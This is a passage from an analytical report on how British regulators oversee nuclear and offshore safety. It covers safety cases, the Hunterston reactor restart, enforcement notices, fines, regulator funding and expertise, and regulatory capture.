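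The hardest question concerned cracks that might form during the earthquake. While developing this case and similar ones, EDF found that its model of the core had not properly represented how the building would rock, and that some of the keys holding the bricks together could be up to 45 per cent weaker than it had assumed. ONR wanted firmer evidence that the core would have a margin left. EDF then calculated that the earthquake might leave up to 100 more bricks with two or more cracks, bringing the total to about 150, half the tolerable level.

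This took much longer than EDF had planned. In 2019 it moved its restart date from 1 October to 15 January 2020, according to Utility Week, and said that its discussions with ONR had made the remaining steps clearer. ONR agreed to the restart on 27 August 2020, 29 months after the inspection. EDF could run the reactor for about six months, and would then have to inspect the core again and submit a new case if it wanted to continue. In April 2021, according to Nuclear Engineering International, ONR allowed both reactors a last run of about six months each before EDF began to remove their fuel.

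EDF did not repair the core, so the plant itself was no safer after the wait, but the evidence about it was better. In May 2018 EDF had said that the reactor could restart, and it later had to correct its analysis for the rocking and the weaker keys. The corrected analysis still supported a restart, but neither EDF nor ONR could have known that in 2018, so the argument that 29 months without electricity achieved little relies on hindsight.

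### Problems with the power to refuse

A regulator that must give permission may come to share responsibility for the decision. After an accident, the public would ask why ONR had agreed, and a firm on trial would surely tell the jury that the experts had read its plans and raised no objection. The law is clear that the duty stays with the firm, but HSE says that people increasingly rely on regulators for reassurance. Many would probably take acceptance of a safety case as a guarantee.

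A regulator also becomes involved in the design when it suggests solutions. HSE told EDF and AREVA that a backup without computers might be a way forward, and they adopted one, so HSE would have found it awkward to reject the idea later. Regulators usually protect themselves by describing the weakness and leaving the design to the firm, as the three regulators did when they said that different solutions could be acceptable in different countries. That can leave the firm guessing what the regulator will accept, as the Taskforce complained.

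Early approval creates a different problem. By the time a design is detailed enough to assess fully, the developer may have signed contracts and poured concrete, and a regulator that has accepted the concept will find it hard to reject the detailed design. ONR responds by requiring that open questions be resolved before specific later stages. In its 2011 report, it required answers to some questions about the EPR before construction, others before control equipment arrived on site, and others before the operator loaded fuel. This works only if ONR is prepared to stop a multibillion-pound project at one of those stages, which the developer may doubt.

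Firms may respond to the threat of delay by writing more. An extra 200 pages of analysis cost little compared with a month's lost output, so a nervous manager will include them, and the inspector then takes longer to find the argument. Dallas warns inspectors about submissions with vast amounts of evidence and very little argument. Inspectors can also sample, tracing a few claims to their source, because the other pages add nothing to that check. Firms would have more reason to be brief if regulators rejected bloated submissions as readily as thin ones.

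Waiting can also be dangerous. At Sellafield in Cumbria, decades-old ponds hold spent nuclear fuel, which remains a hazard until someone removes it. ONR admits that it was one of several bodies that had slowed this work, partly because people thought it wanted "gold plating". It later accepted simpler equipment and safety arguments so that the operator could empty the ponds sooner, and the amount of radioactive material in the oldest pond fell by 70 per cent. Permissioning works best when the plant is safe during the wait, as an unbuilt reactor is.

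Governments may want a decision sooner than inspectors do. Ministers cannot ordinarily order ONR to approve a particular plant, but they can make their wishes known. In a 2020 guide, ONR's chief inspector described its independence in decision-making as "absolute" but also said that ONR had to be responsive to government expectations. One of his examples is HMS Albion, an amphibious warship in a dry dock at Devonport, next to the nuclear submarine HMS Vanguard. Getting the ship out required mobile cranes that the dockyard's safety case did not cover, and the Ministry of Defence did not want to wait. The dockyard wrote an additional safety submission. ONR shortened its review by relying on earlier analysis and inspections, and gave permission in time.

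ONR presents this as proportionate regulation, and it may well have been, since the dockyard had put the cranes under the control of the people responsible for the submarine's dock. But an outsider cannot tell from ONR's account whether ONR would have been satisfied as quickly if the ship had been less important. Dallas sensibly proposes that in such cases time pressure should be allowed to affect which submission an inspector takes first and how many areas they sample, but not how deeply they examine each one.

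Several of these problems become smaller if the regulator can grant partial permission. After engineers found a crack in a boiler component at Heysham 1, a power station in Lancashire, EDF wanted to return three unaffected reactors there and at Hartlepool to full power. EDF considered its case robust, but ONR thought it depended too heavily on a computer model of boiler temperatures that nobody had checked against measurements. ONR let the reactors run at an intermediate power while EDF collected the data. The model turned out to be accurate, and ONR then allowed full power. EDF lost less output than it would have under a refusal.

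### New plants and running plants

The EPR inspectors obtained a new safety system, whereas the Hunterston inspectors obtained better analysis and a short operating period. Much of the difference comes from the age of the plants. A designer can add a backup system by changing drawings, but nobody can replace the graphite bricks in an old core. The legal test also makes allowance for existing plants, so a regulator that doesn't require a measure at the design stage may never be entitled to require it later.

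Delay costs a developer far more during construction than before it. At first the developer has spent relatively little, so it can put up with a long assessment or abandon the project. Abandoning it would trouble a government that wanted the power station, which gives the developer some leverage of its own. Once construction is under way, a company that has spent £10 billion and pays 5 per cent interest loses about £1.4 million for each day of delay. It will agree to almost anything that gets the work moving again, but by then any change to the design may mean tearing out finished work, and the government and the lenders will be impatient too.

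A running plant earns money every day, so the threat to stop it is powerful, but the regulator needs an occasion to use it. A new plant needs permission to start, while an existing one normally keeps running until its licence conditions require a shutdown, the operator wants to change something, or an inspector intervenes. At Hunterston, EDF's own safety case provided the occasion by setting a limit of 350 cracked bricks. Without that limit, ONR would have had to argue for its own number while the reactor was still running, against a company that knew the core better.

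## Inspecting, issuing notices and defending them in court

The regulator has to send inspectors to find out whether the firm running a plant does what its safety case describes. If the firm falls short, the inspectors can persuade or order it to change, or take it to court.

### What an inspector gets to see

Most nuclear inspections last between half a day and a few days. Under ONR's *General inspection guide*, inspectors examine samples and announce most visits in advance so that the right staff and records are available. The lead inspector typically starts preparing one or two months ahead and sends the firm a proposed scope. The firm may suggest changes to it, but ONR advises inspectors not to share their questions beforehand. ONR can also inspect any site unannounced.

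A firm given a month's warning of an inspection can repaint a handrail or find a missing certificate, but it can hardly clear thousands of hours of overdue maintenance. On an announced visit, an inspector may therefore learn more from the maintenance records than from a tour.

In offshore inspections, HSE scores each topic from 10 (exemplary) to 60 (unacceptable). According to HSE's *Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide*, operators that manage risk relatively badly can expect more frequent and deeper inspections. After a visit, HSE writes to the operator and copies the letter to the workers' elected safety representatives, who can then see whether the operator does what HSE asked. HSE initially allows 56 days to close each issue, with 28 for the operator to respond and 28 for inspectors to assess the response.

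### Advice, notices and prosecution

An inspector who finds a problem has four main ways to act under the 1974 Act.

| Action | When the inspector may use it | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Advice or a letter | Whenever the firm could or should do better | No legal force, but it counts against the firm if the problem recurs |
| Improvement notice | The inspector believes the firm is breaking the law, or has broken it and is likely to do so again | The firm must fix the problem by a set date, at least 21 days away. An appeal suspends the notice |
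| Prohibition notice | The inspector believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury | The firm must stop the activity, usually at once. The notice stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it |
| Prosecution | There is enough evidence of an offence, and prosecution is in the public interest | A criminal record and a fine, which has no upper limit in serious cases |

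In Scotland, inspectors can only recommend prosecution, and the public prosecutor decides. Ignoring a notice is itself a crime, and is usually much easier to prove than the original breach.

A prohibition notice suits an inspector who knows less than the firm. It doesn't require a breach of the law, so the inspector need not show that a further precaution was reasonably practicable. But it is a drastic step, because it can stop a platform's production. ONR tells its inspectors to try influence first, even when the danger is immediate, and to consult colleagues before using their powers (Foy, 2018, *ONR Enforcement Management Model*).

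### The Enforcement Management Model

HSE wants different inspectors to make similar choices in similar cases, so its *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* gives them a seven-step method. The model guides inspectors but does not bind them.

Suppose an inspector on a North Sea platform finds a flexible hose carrying high-pressure gas. Its cover has split and the reinforcement is fraying. The operator has no register of its hoses, and nobody knows when this one was last tested. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)* lists damaged hoses in hazardous service and missing registers as matters of evident concern.

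The inspector first decides what the problem is. HSE wants inspectors to look for underlying causes, so here the inspector treats the split hose as a symptom and gives priority to how the operator manages all its hoses.

The second step is to deal with any risk of serious injury. If the hose burst, the gas could ignite and kill several people, so the inspector prohibits use of the hose. That removes the immediate danger but leaves the other hoses unchecked.

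In the third step, the inspector compares the actual risk with the benchmark risk, which is the risk that would remain if the operator met the relevant standard. Both depend on how serious the harm could be, how likely it is and how many people it could affect. HSE judges the actual risk by what could have happened, so at this stage it doesn't matter that the hose has not yet burst. The inspector rates serious injury to several people as "probable", but its likelihood would be negligible if the hoses were sound and regularly tested. The difference between the actual and benchmark risks is called the risk gap. It can be nominal, moderate, substantial or extreme, and in this case it is extreme.

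Inspectors do not normally calculate these probabilities, and a firm that knows the hose's history can argue that "probable" should be "possible". That might reduce the gap and therefore the penalty.

The fourth step produces what HSE calls the initial enforcement expectation, which depends on the gap and on the authority of the standard the operator has missed. A defined standard comes from legislation or an Approved Code of Practice. An established standard is published or commonly known, such as industry guidance. An interpretative standard is either an unpublished one held by HSE's specialists or one the inspector has worked out from first principles.

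| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| Nominal | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

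The Energy Institute, a professional body, publishes guidelines on managing flexible hoses, so the standard is established. The inspector should expect to issue an improvement notice and to consider prosecution.

If the hose were a new type with no published guidance, the same danger would lead only to an improvement notice, or only to a letter if the gap were substantial. It is fair to go easier on a firm that had no standard to follow, but this makes HSE's method most lenient when a firm uses new technology, which is also when the firm's advantage in knowledge over the regulator is likely to be greatest.

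In the fifth step, the inspector considers duty-holder factors, which include earlier incidents and enforcement, actual harm, the firm's inspection record, general conditions on site, and whether the firm deliberately broke the law to save money. The inspector then usually confirms the expected action or moves it up or down one level. If HSE had written to this operator about its hoses a year earlier, the case for prosecution would be stronger. A firm with a good record might receive a letter instead of an improvement notice, but HSE does not let a good record excuse an extreme failure to meet a clear and well-known standard.

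Sixth, the inspector considers strategic factors, asking whether the action would serve the public interest, protect vulnerable people, secure lasting compliance and influence other firms. HSE also weighs the cost of a case against the needs of its other work. A firm that can afford a long trial makes prosecution more expensive, so its wealth may count in its favour, even if nobody acknowledges this.

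Finally, the inspector decides what action to take, and in this case might give the operator two months to list and test every hose and replace any that failed. HSE would normally also prosecute if someone had died because of the breach, or if the operator had ignored a notice, deliberately given false information about a significant risk or intentionally obstructed the inspectors. False information and obstruction matter a great deal to a regulator that depends on firms for its information.

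ONR used HSE's model until 2018, when it introduced its own because HSE's did not cover all of ONR's powers or the particular risks of the nuclear industry. ONR's inspectors start from a baseline level of enforcement, which duty-holder factors can raise. When ONR applied the new model to many past cases, it consistently reached the same level of enforcement as before. ONR does not use the model when a licensee asks for permission, because a plant that has not started poses no actual risk. Instead, inspectors look at the gap between the safety case and what they expected it to demonstrate, and can refuse permission.

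### Key Programme 3

HSE also has a table for firms that break the terms of a permission. One row covers a firm that complies fully but still has a risk gap. HSE expects no action in that case, but adds that the permissioning document may need review. Offshore, firms have more often had the opposite problem of good documents and neglected equipment.

In Key Programme 3, which ran from 2004 to 2007, HSE inspectors visited nearly 100 offshore installations, about 40 per cent of those in British waters, including fixed platforms, floating production vessels and mobile drilling rigs. They used a template to rate 17 elements red, amber or green, including maintenance backlogs, deferred repairs and the physical state of the plant. They also watched crews test safety-critical equipment, so they did not have to rely on the operators' records.

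All of these installations needed an accepted safety case, but HSE found wide variations in how well operators maintained the installations, even between platforms belonging to the same company. Some of the worst results were for the state of the plant and overdue maintenance of safety-critical equipment. Operators often said that the run-down parts were not critical to safety. HSE also found that many senior managers made too little use of the information they had about their plant's condition, and that engineers had lost influence within their companies.

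Overdue maintenance can undermine a safety case. Suppose a fire pump develops a hidden fault once every 10 years on average. If the crew tests the pump every month and repairs any fault at once, a fault lasts about two weeks, and the pump is out of action about 0.4 per cent of the time. With the same tests but a six-month wait for each repair, the pump is out of action about 5 per cent of the time, more than ten times as much of the time as the unchanged safety case assumes.

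An inspector can check whether repairs are taking longer than the safety case assumes by comparing its repair times with the operator's list of outstanding repairs, which an assessor reading only the safety case would not see. This comparison takes far less expertise than checking the whole risk model, and the operator would find it hard to dispute its own records.

HSE returned to the subject in 2009 and found that the industry had worked hard to improve its plant but had more to do. It then ran another programme, on ageing installations, and reported the results in 2014. But backlogs persisted. In 2023 Energy Voice obtained 28 inspection letters in which HSE had raised serious issues on 15 platforms. Some platforms had thousands of hours of safety-critical work outstanding, and on one, tape was holding a helideck fire extinguisher together.

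HSE inspected 13 production operators between January 2022 and May 2024 to see how well their leaders managed major hazards (HSE, 2025). Companies had begun to share more of what they learned, but HSE also found the industry willing to let its barriers against major accidents deteriorate further instead of repairing them (Cedrec, *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme*). Samantha Peace, who led HSE's energy division, said poor maintenance management could be "a very strong indicator of key failures in the safety management system", according to Energy Voice.

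### What the offshore figures show

The quarterly counts in HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) add up to 67 releases of oil, gas or other hydrocarbons in 2025, down from 92 in 2024. None was major in either year. HSE has not validated these figures and describes them as unofficial.

HSE's latest annual report covers 2024. *HSE highlights ‘inadequate’ offshore isolation practices*, in The Chemical Engineer, reports that HSE recorded 180 dangerous occurrences and no deaths that year, and that 30 per cent of its 477 inspection scores were poor or worse. The training company Astutis reports that HSE raised 616 cases of non-compliance with operators and issued 21 improvement notices and two prohibition notices. There were no offshore prosecutions, down from three in 2023.

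The evidence that HSE caused the fall in releases is weak. If releases happened independently and at a constant rate, the totals for two years would differ by 25 or more about one time in 20 by chance. The 2024 total was also unusually high because of 29 releases in its last quarter.

The count also combines very different events. HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report* (2026) defines releases to include leaks from wells, from process equipment and from pipelines within 500 metres of an installation, as well as dangerous escapes of other hydrocarbons, such as helicopter fuel. Severity ratings need careful interpretation too. HSE (2025) said that some significant gas releases in 2024 had received a lower rating because of where they happened or how likely they were to escalate. The count also depends on operators reporting releases to HSE.

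The number of non-compliance cases HSE raises partly reflects how much it inspects and what it looks for. It raised 752 in 2021, according to HSE (2022), and 1,083 in 2022, according to Pinsent Masons, but this increase does not necessarily mean that platforms became more dangerous.

These figures cannot isolate the effect of the safety case regime, because every installation is subject to it, leaving no comparison group. A comparison with the years before 1993 would also capture the effects of new shutdown valves, better technology and other changes companies made after Piper Alpha. Since then, oil production has fallen, which could reduce the number of leaks, and platforms have aged, which could increase it. Disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha, which the regime exists to prevent, are so rare that several decades without one would be only weak evidence that it works.

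### Chevron's corroded stairs

An inspector cannot always wait for good evidence. In April 2013 HSE inspectors visited Captain, a North Sea platform operated by Chevron, and found corrosion on the stairways and gratings leading to the helideck. They concluded that the metal was too weak to be safe, and one of them served a prohibition notice.

Chevron appealed. It also removed the metalwork and had it tested onshore. The metal passed the British Standard strength test, and the resulting report concluded that nobody had been at risk of falling through.

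HSE argued that the employment tribunal should ignore Chevron's report. An inspector may serve a prohibition notice if "of the opinion" that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury. In HSE's view, the tribunal therefore had to ask whether that opinion was reasonable, given what the inspector knew or ought to have known at the time. The Court of Appeal in England took a similar view in *Hague v Rotary Yorkshire* (2015). But the tribunal in Scotland considered the report and cancelled the notice, and the Court of Session upheld its decision.

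In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Scottish courts. Lady Black accepted that the inspector's opinion is what matters when serving the notice. However, an appeal is against the notice, not the opinion, so the tribunal has to decide whether the risk existed. It may consider any evidence about the state of the platform at the time of the notice, including evidence that appeared later. Later repairs are irrelevant because they do not show what the platform's stairs were like when the inspector served the notice in April 2013.

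HSE worried that inspectors would be less willing to act if later evidence could overturn their notices. Lady Black thought the power to issue notices would remain just as effective, because an inspector could still stop an activity immediately, and cancelling a notice that later proved unnecessary would not mean that the inspector had acted unreasonably.

She was right about the law, and it would be odd to uphold a notice about weak stairs after tests had shown they were strong. But the judgment favours firms with money. Chevron owned the stairs and could pay a laboratory to test them. If the metal had failed, the company could have dropped its appeal. A tribunal is therefore more likely to see a firm's test results when they help the firm, unless the inspector asks for all of them.

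An inspector who has to act early should therefore start collecting evidence for an appeal on the same day, by photographing and measuring the damage, taking samples and asking the firm to preserve any parts it removes. The regulator could also propose a joint test, or at least send its own expert to watch the firm's. This needs a budget, but the judgment also lets the inspector use results that arrive after the notice. If HSE had tested the stairs and they had broken, the tribunal could have considered that too.

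The dispute lasted almost five years, but HSE did not have to win it to protect the workers, because Chevron had to stop using the stairs at once. An improvement notice would have protected them less, since Chevron's appeal would have suspended it.

### Fines and turnover

Prosecution is also slow, but it usually succeeds. Hill Dickinson's *HSE fines and enforcement update* describes cases that took from under 18 months to almost five years to reach court. Across all industries, HSE completed 246 prosecutions in 2024/25, with a conviction rate of 96 per cent and fines of more than £33 million, according to DAC Beachcroft. That is an average of about £140,000 per conviction, but many of the defendants were small firms.

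These are three nuclear and offshore fines under the 1974 Act, with approximate turnovers:

| Company and year of fine | Incident | Fine | Annual turnover | Fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWE, 2018 | Electrical flash that narrowly missed seriously injuring a worker in 2017 | £1 million | £1 billion | 0.1% |
| Sellafield Ltd, 2019 | Plutonium contamination of a worker in 2017 | £380,000 | £2 billion | 0.02% |
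| BP Exploration Operating Company, 2024 | Worker's fatal fall from the Unity platform in 2014 | £650,000 | £170 billion (whole BP group) | 0.0004% |

The Sellafield fine is equivalent to about £8 for somebody earning £40,000 a year. The BP comparison is less fair because a court starts with the turnover of the company it is sentencing, and this subsidiary is much smaller than the group.

Since 2016, courts in England and Wales have followed a sentencing guideline that was meant to make fines more painful. Under the guideline, a fine should have a real economic impact on the company's managers and shareholders. For a company with a turnover of £50 million or more, the starting point for the worst breaches is £4 million and the range extends to £10 million. Courts may go higher for very large companies. But they also consider how likely the breach was to cause harm and how serious that harm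 could have been, and they reduce the fine for a guilty plea.

Taxpayers fund almost all of Sellafield's work and most of AWE's, so fining either operator mostly moves public money around. A conviction can still embarrass managers and damage their careers, which may sometimes be a greater deterrent than the fine.

The sums are too small to change many of a commercial firm's decisions. The reactor operator in the earlier example would save £1 million by refusing to install a separate power supply. If it put its chance of prosecution at 1 in 50 and the likely fine at £1 million, its expected fine would be only £20,000. A prohibition notice that stopped the reactor would soon cost the operator more than that, but an inspector might struggle to justify one over an accident expected once in 20,000 years. Prohibition notices are more useful against hazards like a frayed gas hose than against flaws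 in a plant's design.

### Does persuasion work if prosecution is rare?

The usual defence of a regulator that prosecutes so little comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if the firm does not respond. They drew this as a pyramid, with most cases ending at the bottom in advice or a warning. The next levels are civil and then criminal penalties, and at the top the regulator suspends or revokes the firm's licence.

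They had two main reasons for starting with persuasion. It is cheap, so a regulator can save its money for dealing with firms that resist. Punishment can also make a cooperative firm defensive. If a manager reports a leak and HSE prosecutes the company for it, other managers may report less.

Part of the argument comes from game theory. A regulator and a firm deal with each other repeatedly, and both usually do better if the firm complies and the regulator is flexible than if the firm evades the rules and the regulator enforces every detail. The regulator can encourage compliance by being flexible while the firm cooperates, punishing it when it cheats, and forgiving it once it complies again.

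Persuasion works in this scheme because the firm knows that sanctions may follow. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators could rely on persuasion if they had severe sanctions in reserve. They also wanted plenty of steps in between, because a firm will not believe that a regulator would close it down over a minor breach. Britain has most of these steps, although HSE and ONR usually have to go through the criminal courts to impose a fine.

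The regulator also has to know when the firm is cheating. An inspector who never sees the maintenance backlog will keep cooperating after the operator has stopped. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a third party, such as a trade union or campaign group, the same information as the regulator and a place in the negotiations. Copying inspection letters to safety representatives is a modest version of this.

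Steve Tombs and David Whyte made the best-known British criticism of responsive regulation in *Transcending the deregulation debate?* (2013). They argued that governments had used its language to justify less enforcement, while HSE's inspections, investigations and prosecutions all fell. A firm that is rarely inspected and almost never prosecuted has little reason to fear the sanctions at the top of the pyramid. If it disagrees with a warning, it can treat it as advice and carry on as before.

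Whether problems return after a warning is a better test of enforcement than the number of prosecutions, because a regulator whose warnings always worked would not need to prosecute anybody. Offshore operators have had warnings about maintenance since at least Key Programme 3, and HSE was still finding large backlogs of safety-critical work in 2023. Some firms have improved, and old platforms need more repairs each year, but Tombs and Whyte still have the stronger argument on maintenance. Under HSE's own model, an earlier letter is already a reason for stronger action, so HSE could begin by prosecuting operators that leave the same safety-critical repairs undone after a second warning.

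## Giving the regulator enough expertise, money and independence

ONR had the equivalent of 658 full-time staff in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). These staff, some of whom are administrators, cover reactors, fuel plants, decommissioning sites, defence sites, nuclear security and the transport of radioactive material. A single power station under construction can employ several times as many people.

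ONR does not need as many experts as the industry. A designer has to get thousands of details right, whereas an inspector can challenge the design by finding one important claim that the evidence does not support. HSE's inspectors got the EPR's protection systems changed without redesigning the reactor themselves. Inspectors also see how a range of firms work, which Dallas notes helps them spot shortfalls that a firm's own staff have missed through "groupthink".

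But someone at the regulator has to be able to recognise a weak claim, and at Hunterston one graphite specialist was more useful to ONR for this than ten good generalists would have been.

### Staff and pay

| ONR | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Average staff (full-time equivalent) | 668 | 658 |
| Median pay, including bonuses and benefits | £83,713 | £87,184 |
| Staff turnover | 6.7% | 6.1% |
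| Total spending | £105.6 million | £105.7 million |
| Income from the nuclear industry | £98.6 million | £98.5 million |
| Technical support contracts | £2.3 million | £3.6 million |
| External research and support | £2.4 million | £2.6 million |

ONR's spending barely rose, so it fell after inflation. It spent less on staff than it had budgeted, largely because it reduced its workforce sooner than planned. That year, it was assessing three small modular reactor designs, and the government was asking it to work faster. The £10 billion construction project in the earlier example would pay as much interest in 11 weeks as ONR spends in a year.

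The median covers everyone from administrators to senior inspectors. A quarter of the staff earned more than about £108,000, but a specialist may be able to earn more in industry. The union Prospect, which represents specialists at both the regulators and the firms, said in *Time to stop talking and start acting* (2025) that the regulators were short of staff and did not pay market rates. A union has an interest in arguing this, but Prospect supported it with the example of the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which oversees the military programme. That regulator had 95 posts that had been vacant for two years, and people who joined it from private defence firms were still waiting for a promised £12,000 allowance. The government plans to merge it into ONR, which may inherit the vacancies.

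ONR's low turnover is only weak evidence that its pay is adequate. Turnover doesn't count the specialists who never apply because industry pays more, and the overall rate barely reflects the loss of rare skills. If ONR's only two experts on a particular material resigned, its turnover would rise by just 0.3 percentage points. ONR runs retention schemes for what it calls niche skillsets, so it evidently sees the danger.

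According to Prospect, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recognised that ministers were pressing regulators to support growth while the regulators struggled to pay enough to attract and keep good people. Prospect called the Taskforce's report the latest in a series of government-commissioned reports to make this point.

A targeted pay rise would be cheap. An extra £30,000 a year for 50 scarce specialists would cost about £2.2 million including pension and national insurance contributions, or 2 per cent of ONR's spending. Licensees would pay most of it through their fees. The precedent would probably be a bigger problem than the cost, because other public bodies would ask for the same.

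### Charging the industry

The nuclear industry provided 93 per cent of ONR's income in 2025/26. ONR charges licensees and applicants for the work it does on them, under a system called cost recovery. Most of the rest came from a government grant for work that ONR may not charge to industry, such as fire safety. HSE also charges offshore operators for much of its work on them.

Cost recovery suits a regulator that oversees firms richer than itself. A developer with a complicated design pays for the extra scrutiny it needs, and it can't cut off the regulator's funding by refusing to pay, because the fees have a statutory basis. A regulator paid for its time may have little reason to hurry, though ONR makes no profit from a long assessment. Firms may also see each question from the regulator as an added cost.

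The greater weakness is that ONR struggles to prepare for work that nobody is paying for yet. In evidence to the Taskforce, ONR (2025) said that its funding model did not let it build up and invest reserves. If a company plans to submit a design for a reactor cooled by molten salt in three years, ONR ought to start recruiting and training chemists now, but it has no applicant to charge for them. If it waits for the application, its chemists will start three years behind the company's.

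The government pays for some preparation through a programme on advanced nuclear technologies, but ONR's income from this fell from £1.6 million in 2023/24 to £0.8 million in 2025/26. ONR can also borrow from the government for capital investment. The law firm Stephenson Harwood expects a planned Nuclear Regulation Bill to replace rigid cost recovery with more flexible charges, and World Nuclear News reports that ONR supports reform. A small levy on all licensees to pay for skills before they are needed would be a sensible part of that reform.

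### Contractors, research and foreign regulators

No regulator can employ a full-time expert on every subject, so ONR hires technical contractors. They can advise, but only ONR's own staff may make regulatory decisions. An inspector therefore has to understand the advice well enough to defend it, just as a licensee must understand the work of its consultants.

In 2025/26 ONR set aside £8 million for technical support contracts but spent £3.6 million. It had expected to need more help with new reactor designs, but the timing of the programmes changed and its own staff did some of the work. Such an underspend is not necessarily a bad sign, because staff who do an analysis themselves keep the knowledge for the next case.

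Contractors can have conflicts of interest in a small industry. A consultant who knows a particular type of reactor has quite possibly worked for the company that owns it, and may hope to again. ONR can look abroad or to universities for someone with weaker ties to the company, though that person may need months to learn about the plant.

Research is most useful to a regulator when the firm has the only model. At Hunterston, ONR's independent advisers gave it a second forecast to compare with EDF's. ONR spends only about £2.6 million a year in total on external research and support, so it has to save the money for questions on which a whole safety case might depend.

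Foreign regulators may already have examined the same design. ONR works with its American and Canadian counterparts on small reactors, and has joined other regulators in inspecting high-risk suppliers. Some of those inspections found significant shortfalls. A foreign regulator can also tell ONR what a company has agreed to provide elsewhere, for example on the Finnish reactor in the EPR dispute.

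Export law makes it harder for ONR to share information with foreign regulators. ONR does not count as part of the Crown for export purposes, so it needs individual licences to send controlled technical information abroad. A government review, BEIS's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), found that a licence usually took around six months and that five applications had already taken longer. Three years later ONR was still asking for a special licence, and said that foreign regulators often could not understand why it could not share information as freely as they did. Fixing the licensing problem would cost far less than hiring more inspectors.

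Cooperation can also spread mistakes. If ONR accepts an American assessment because the American regulator is competent, and a third regulator then accepts ONR's assessment, all three approvals may rest on one calculation. ONR gets more from a foreign assessment if it uses the time saved to check something the other regulator left out.

### How an inspector samples a safety case

ONR distinguishes targeting (deciding which subjects deserve attention) from sampling (choosing which evidence to examine within them). ONR's *Risk-informed and targeted engagements (RITE)* (2024) tells inspectors to weigh how much harm an activity could do, how much depends on each safety control, and what they already know about the firm from earlier inspections, incident reports and problems elsewhere in the industry. If an error is found in widely used safety software, for example, inspectors might visit every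 plant that relies on it.

Dallas recommends that inspectors first review the main claims of a safety case broadly, then take most of their samples from subjects that are important, novel or very uncertain, and a few from less important ones.

Suppose a safety case claims that a valve will open within 10 seconds if a reactor overheats. The inspector picks this claim because the valve is a new design and much of the cooling depends on it.

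1. The main report refers to a fault study, which assumes that the valve fails once in 1,000 demands.
2. The fault study takes that figure from a reliability report by the valve's supplier.
3. The reliability report cites a series of tests in which the valve always opened in time.
4. The test records show that the supplier ran every test at room temperature, but in an accident the valve would be at 250°C.

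The firm has no evidence for its claim at the temperature that matters, and it now has to provide some, even though the inspector hasn't shown that the valve will stick. The inspector found this out from four documents, without any special knowledge of how to build a valve.

Dallas warns that a weakness found this way is very unlikely to be an isolated case. The inspector should therefore take more samples, but need only check them for the same fault. Here the inspector would check the temperatures at which other safety equipment was tested, which is much quicker than tracing every claim from the beginning. If several tests used the wrong temperature, the problem is how the firm accepts evidence from its suppliers, and replacing one valve would not solve it.

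According to Dallas, three or four samples are generally enough for an inspection, and the inspector should normally choose them. A firm that chose the samples could pick its best work.

### What sampling misses

A rough calculation shows why this works better for some faults than for others. An inspector might choose four claims at random from a safety case that contains 200.

If 80 of the claims rely on the same poor method, the inspector has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only five claims are wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance is about 10 per cent. Targeting raises that to 51 per cent if the inspector can narrow the search to 20 important or novel claims that include three of the five errors.

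Sampling is a good test of whether a firm works carefully, but it can easily miss a single serious mistake by a careful firm. ONR accepts that sampling may leave shortfalls "unrevealed". If inspectors chose their sample for good reasons and found good compliance, ONR sees no need to keep searching, because the legal duty belongs to the firm.

Targeting also depends partly on the firm, because inspectors usually start from its analysis when forming their own view of how much harm an activity could do. If the firm has wrongly classified a hazard as minor, inspectors may never put it on their list. The few samples from supposedly unimportant subjects partly guard against this, so it would be a mistake to drop them to save time.

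A sample of a safety case cannot include a hazard that the document leaves out. Specialists may also each leave a check to the other. An electrical engineer may assume that a colleague in fire safety has checked the cables, while the colleague assumes the engineer has. Even a perfect document may no longer match the plant, as the offshore maintenance backlogs showed, so the regulator has to do some of its sampling on site.

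### Dependence on the industry

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Even without bribery, it can begin in a specialised industry with sensible decisions about whom to hire and which claims to believe.

The people best qualified to assess reactors have often worked for companies that build or run them. A regulator that refused to hire these people would know much less. But an engineer who has used the same method for 15 years may not think to question it, and will probably accept a former colleague's reasoning more easily than an outsider's. ONR also trains its own nuclear engineering apprentices, who bring fewer habits from industry but need years to gain experience.

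Staff can also move from the regulator to the firms it regulates. About 40 people, or 6.1 per cent of staff, leave ONR each year, mainly through retirement or resignation. An inspector who hopes to work for a licensee has a reason not to annoy it, though the licensee may prefer to hire someone known for finding faults. A waiting period before inspectors can join a company they have assessed would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but it would also make the job less attractive to specialists who are already hard to recruit.

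Dependence on a firm's model is harder to avoid. An inspector can ask the firm to change the inputs, but that will not correct for a physical effect missing from the model. EDF's early model at Hunterston did not allow for one cracked brick causing cracks in its neighbours. If the regulator could only have asked for more runs, the results would have become more precise but would still have contained this error.

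ONR has some protections for its inspectors' independence. Dallas tells inspectors to be "forceful" in questioning firms and to tell their managers if they have a conflict of interest or feel they are losing their objectivity. The second instruction is useful but relies on inspectors noticing their own bias. ONR also has other staff review its assessments, which helps most if the reviewer has a different background from the inspector.

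The clearest evidence of capture in these industries comes from inquiries after disasters abroad. A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the power companies had captured the nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident. The regulator and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all electricity at the plant, but the regulator had not made the owner prepare for it. The commission linked this failure to the companies' superior information and expertise. In the United States, the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill found in 2011 that the offshore regulator lacked technical expertise, and that its job of raising revenue from drilling had conflicted with overseeing safety.

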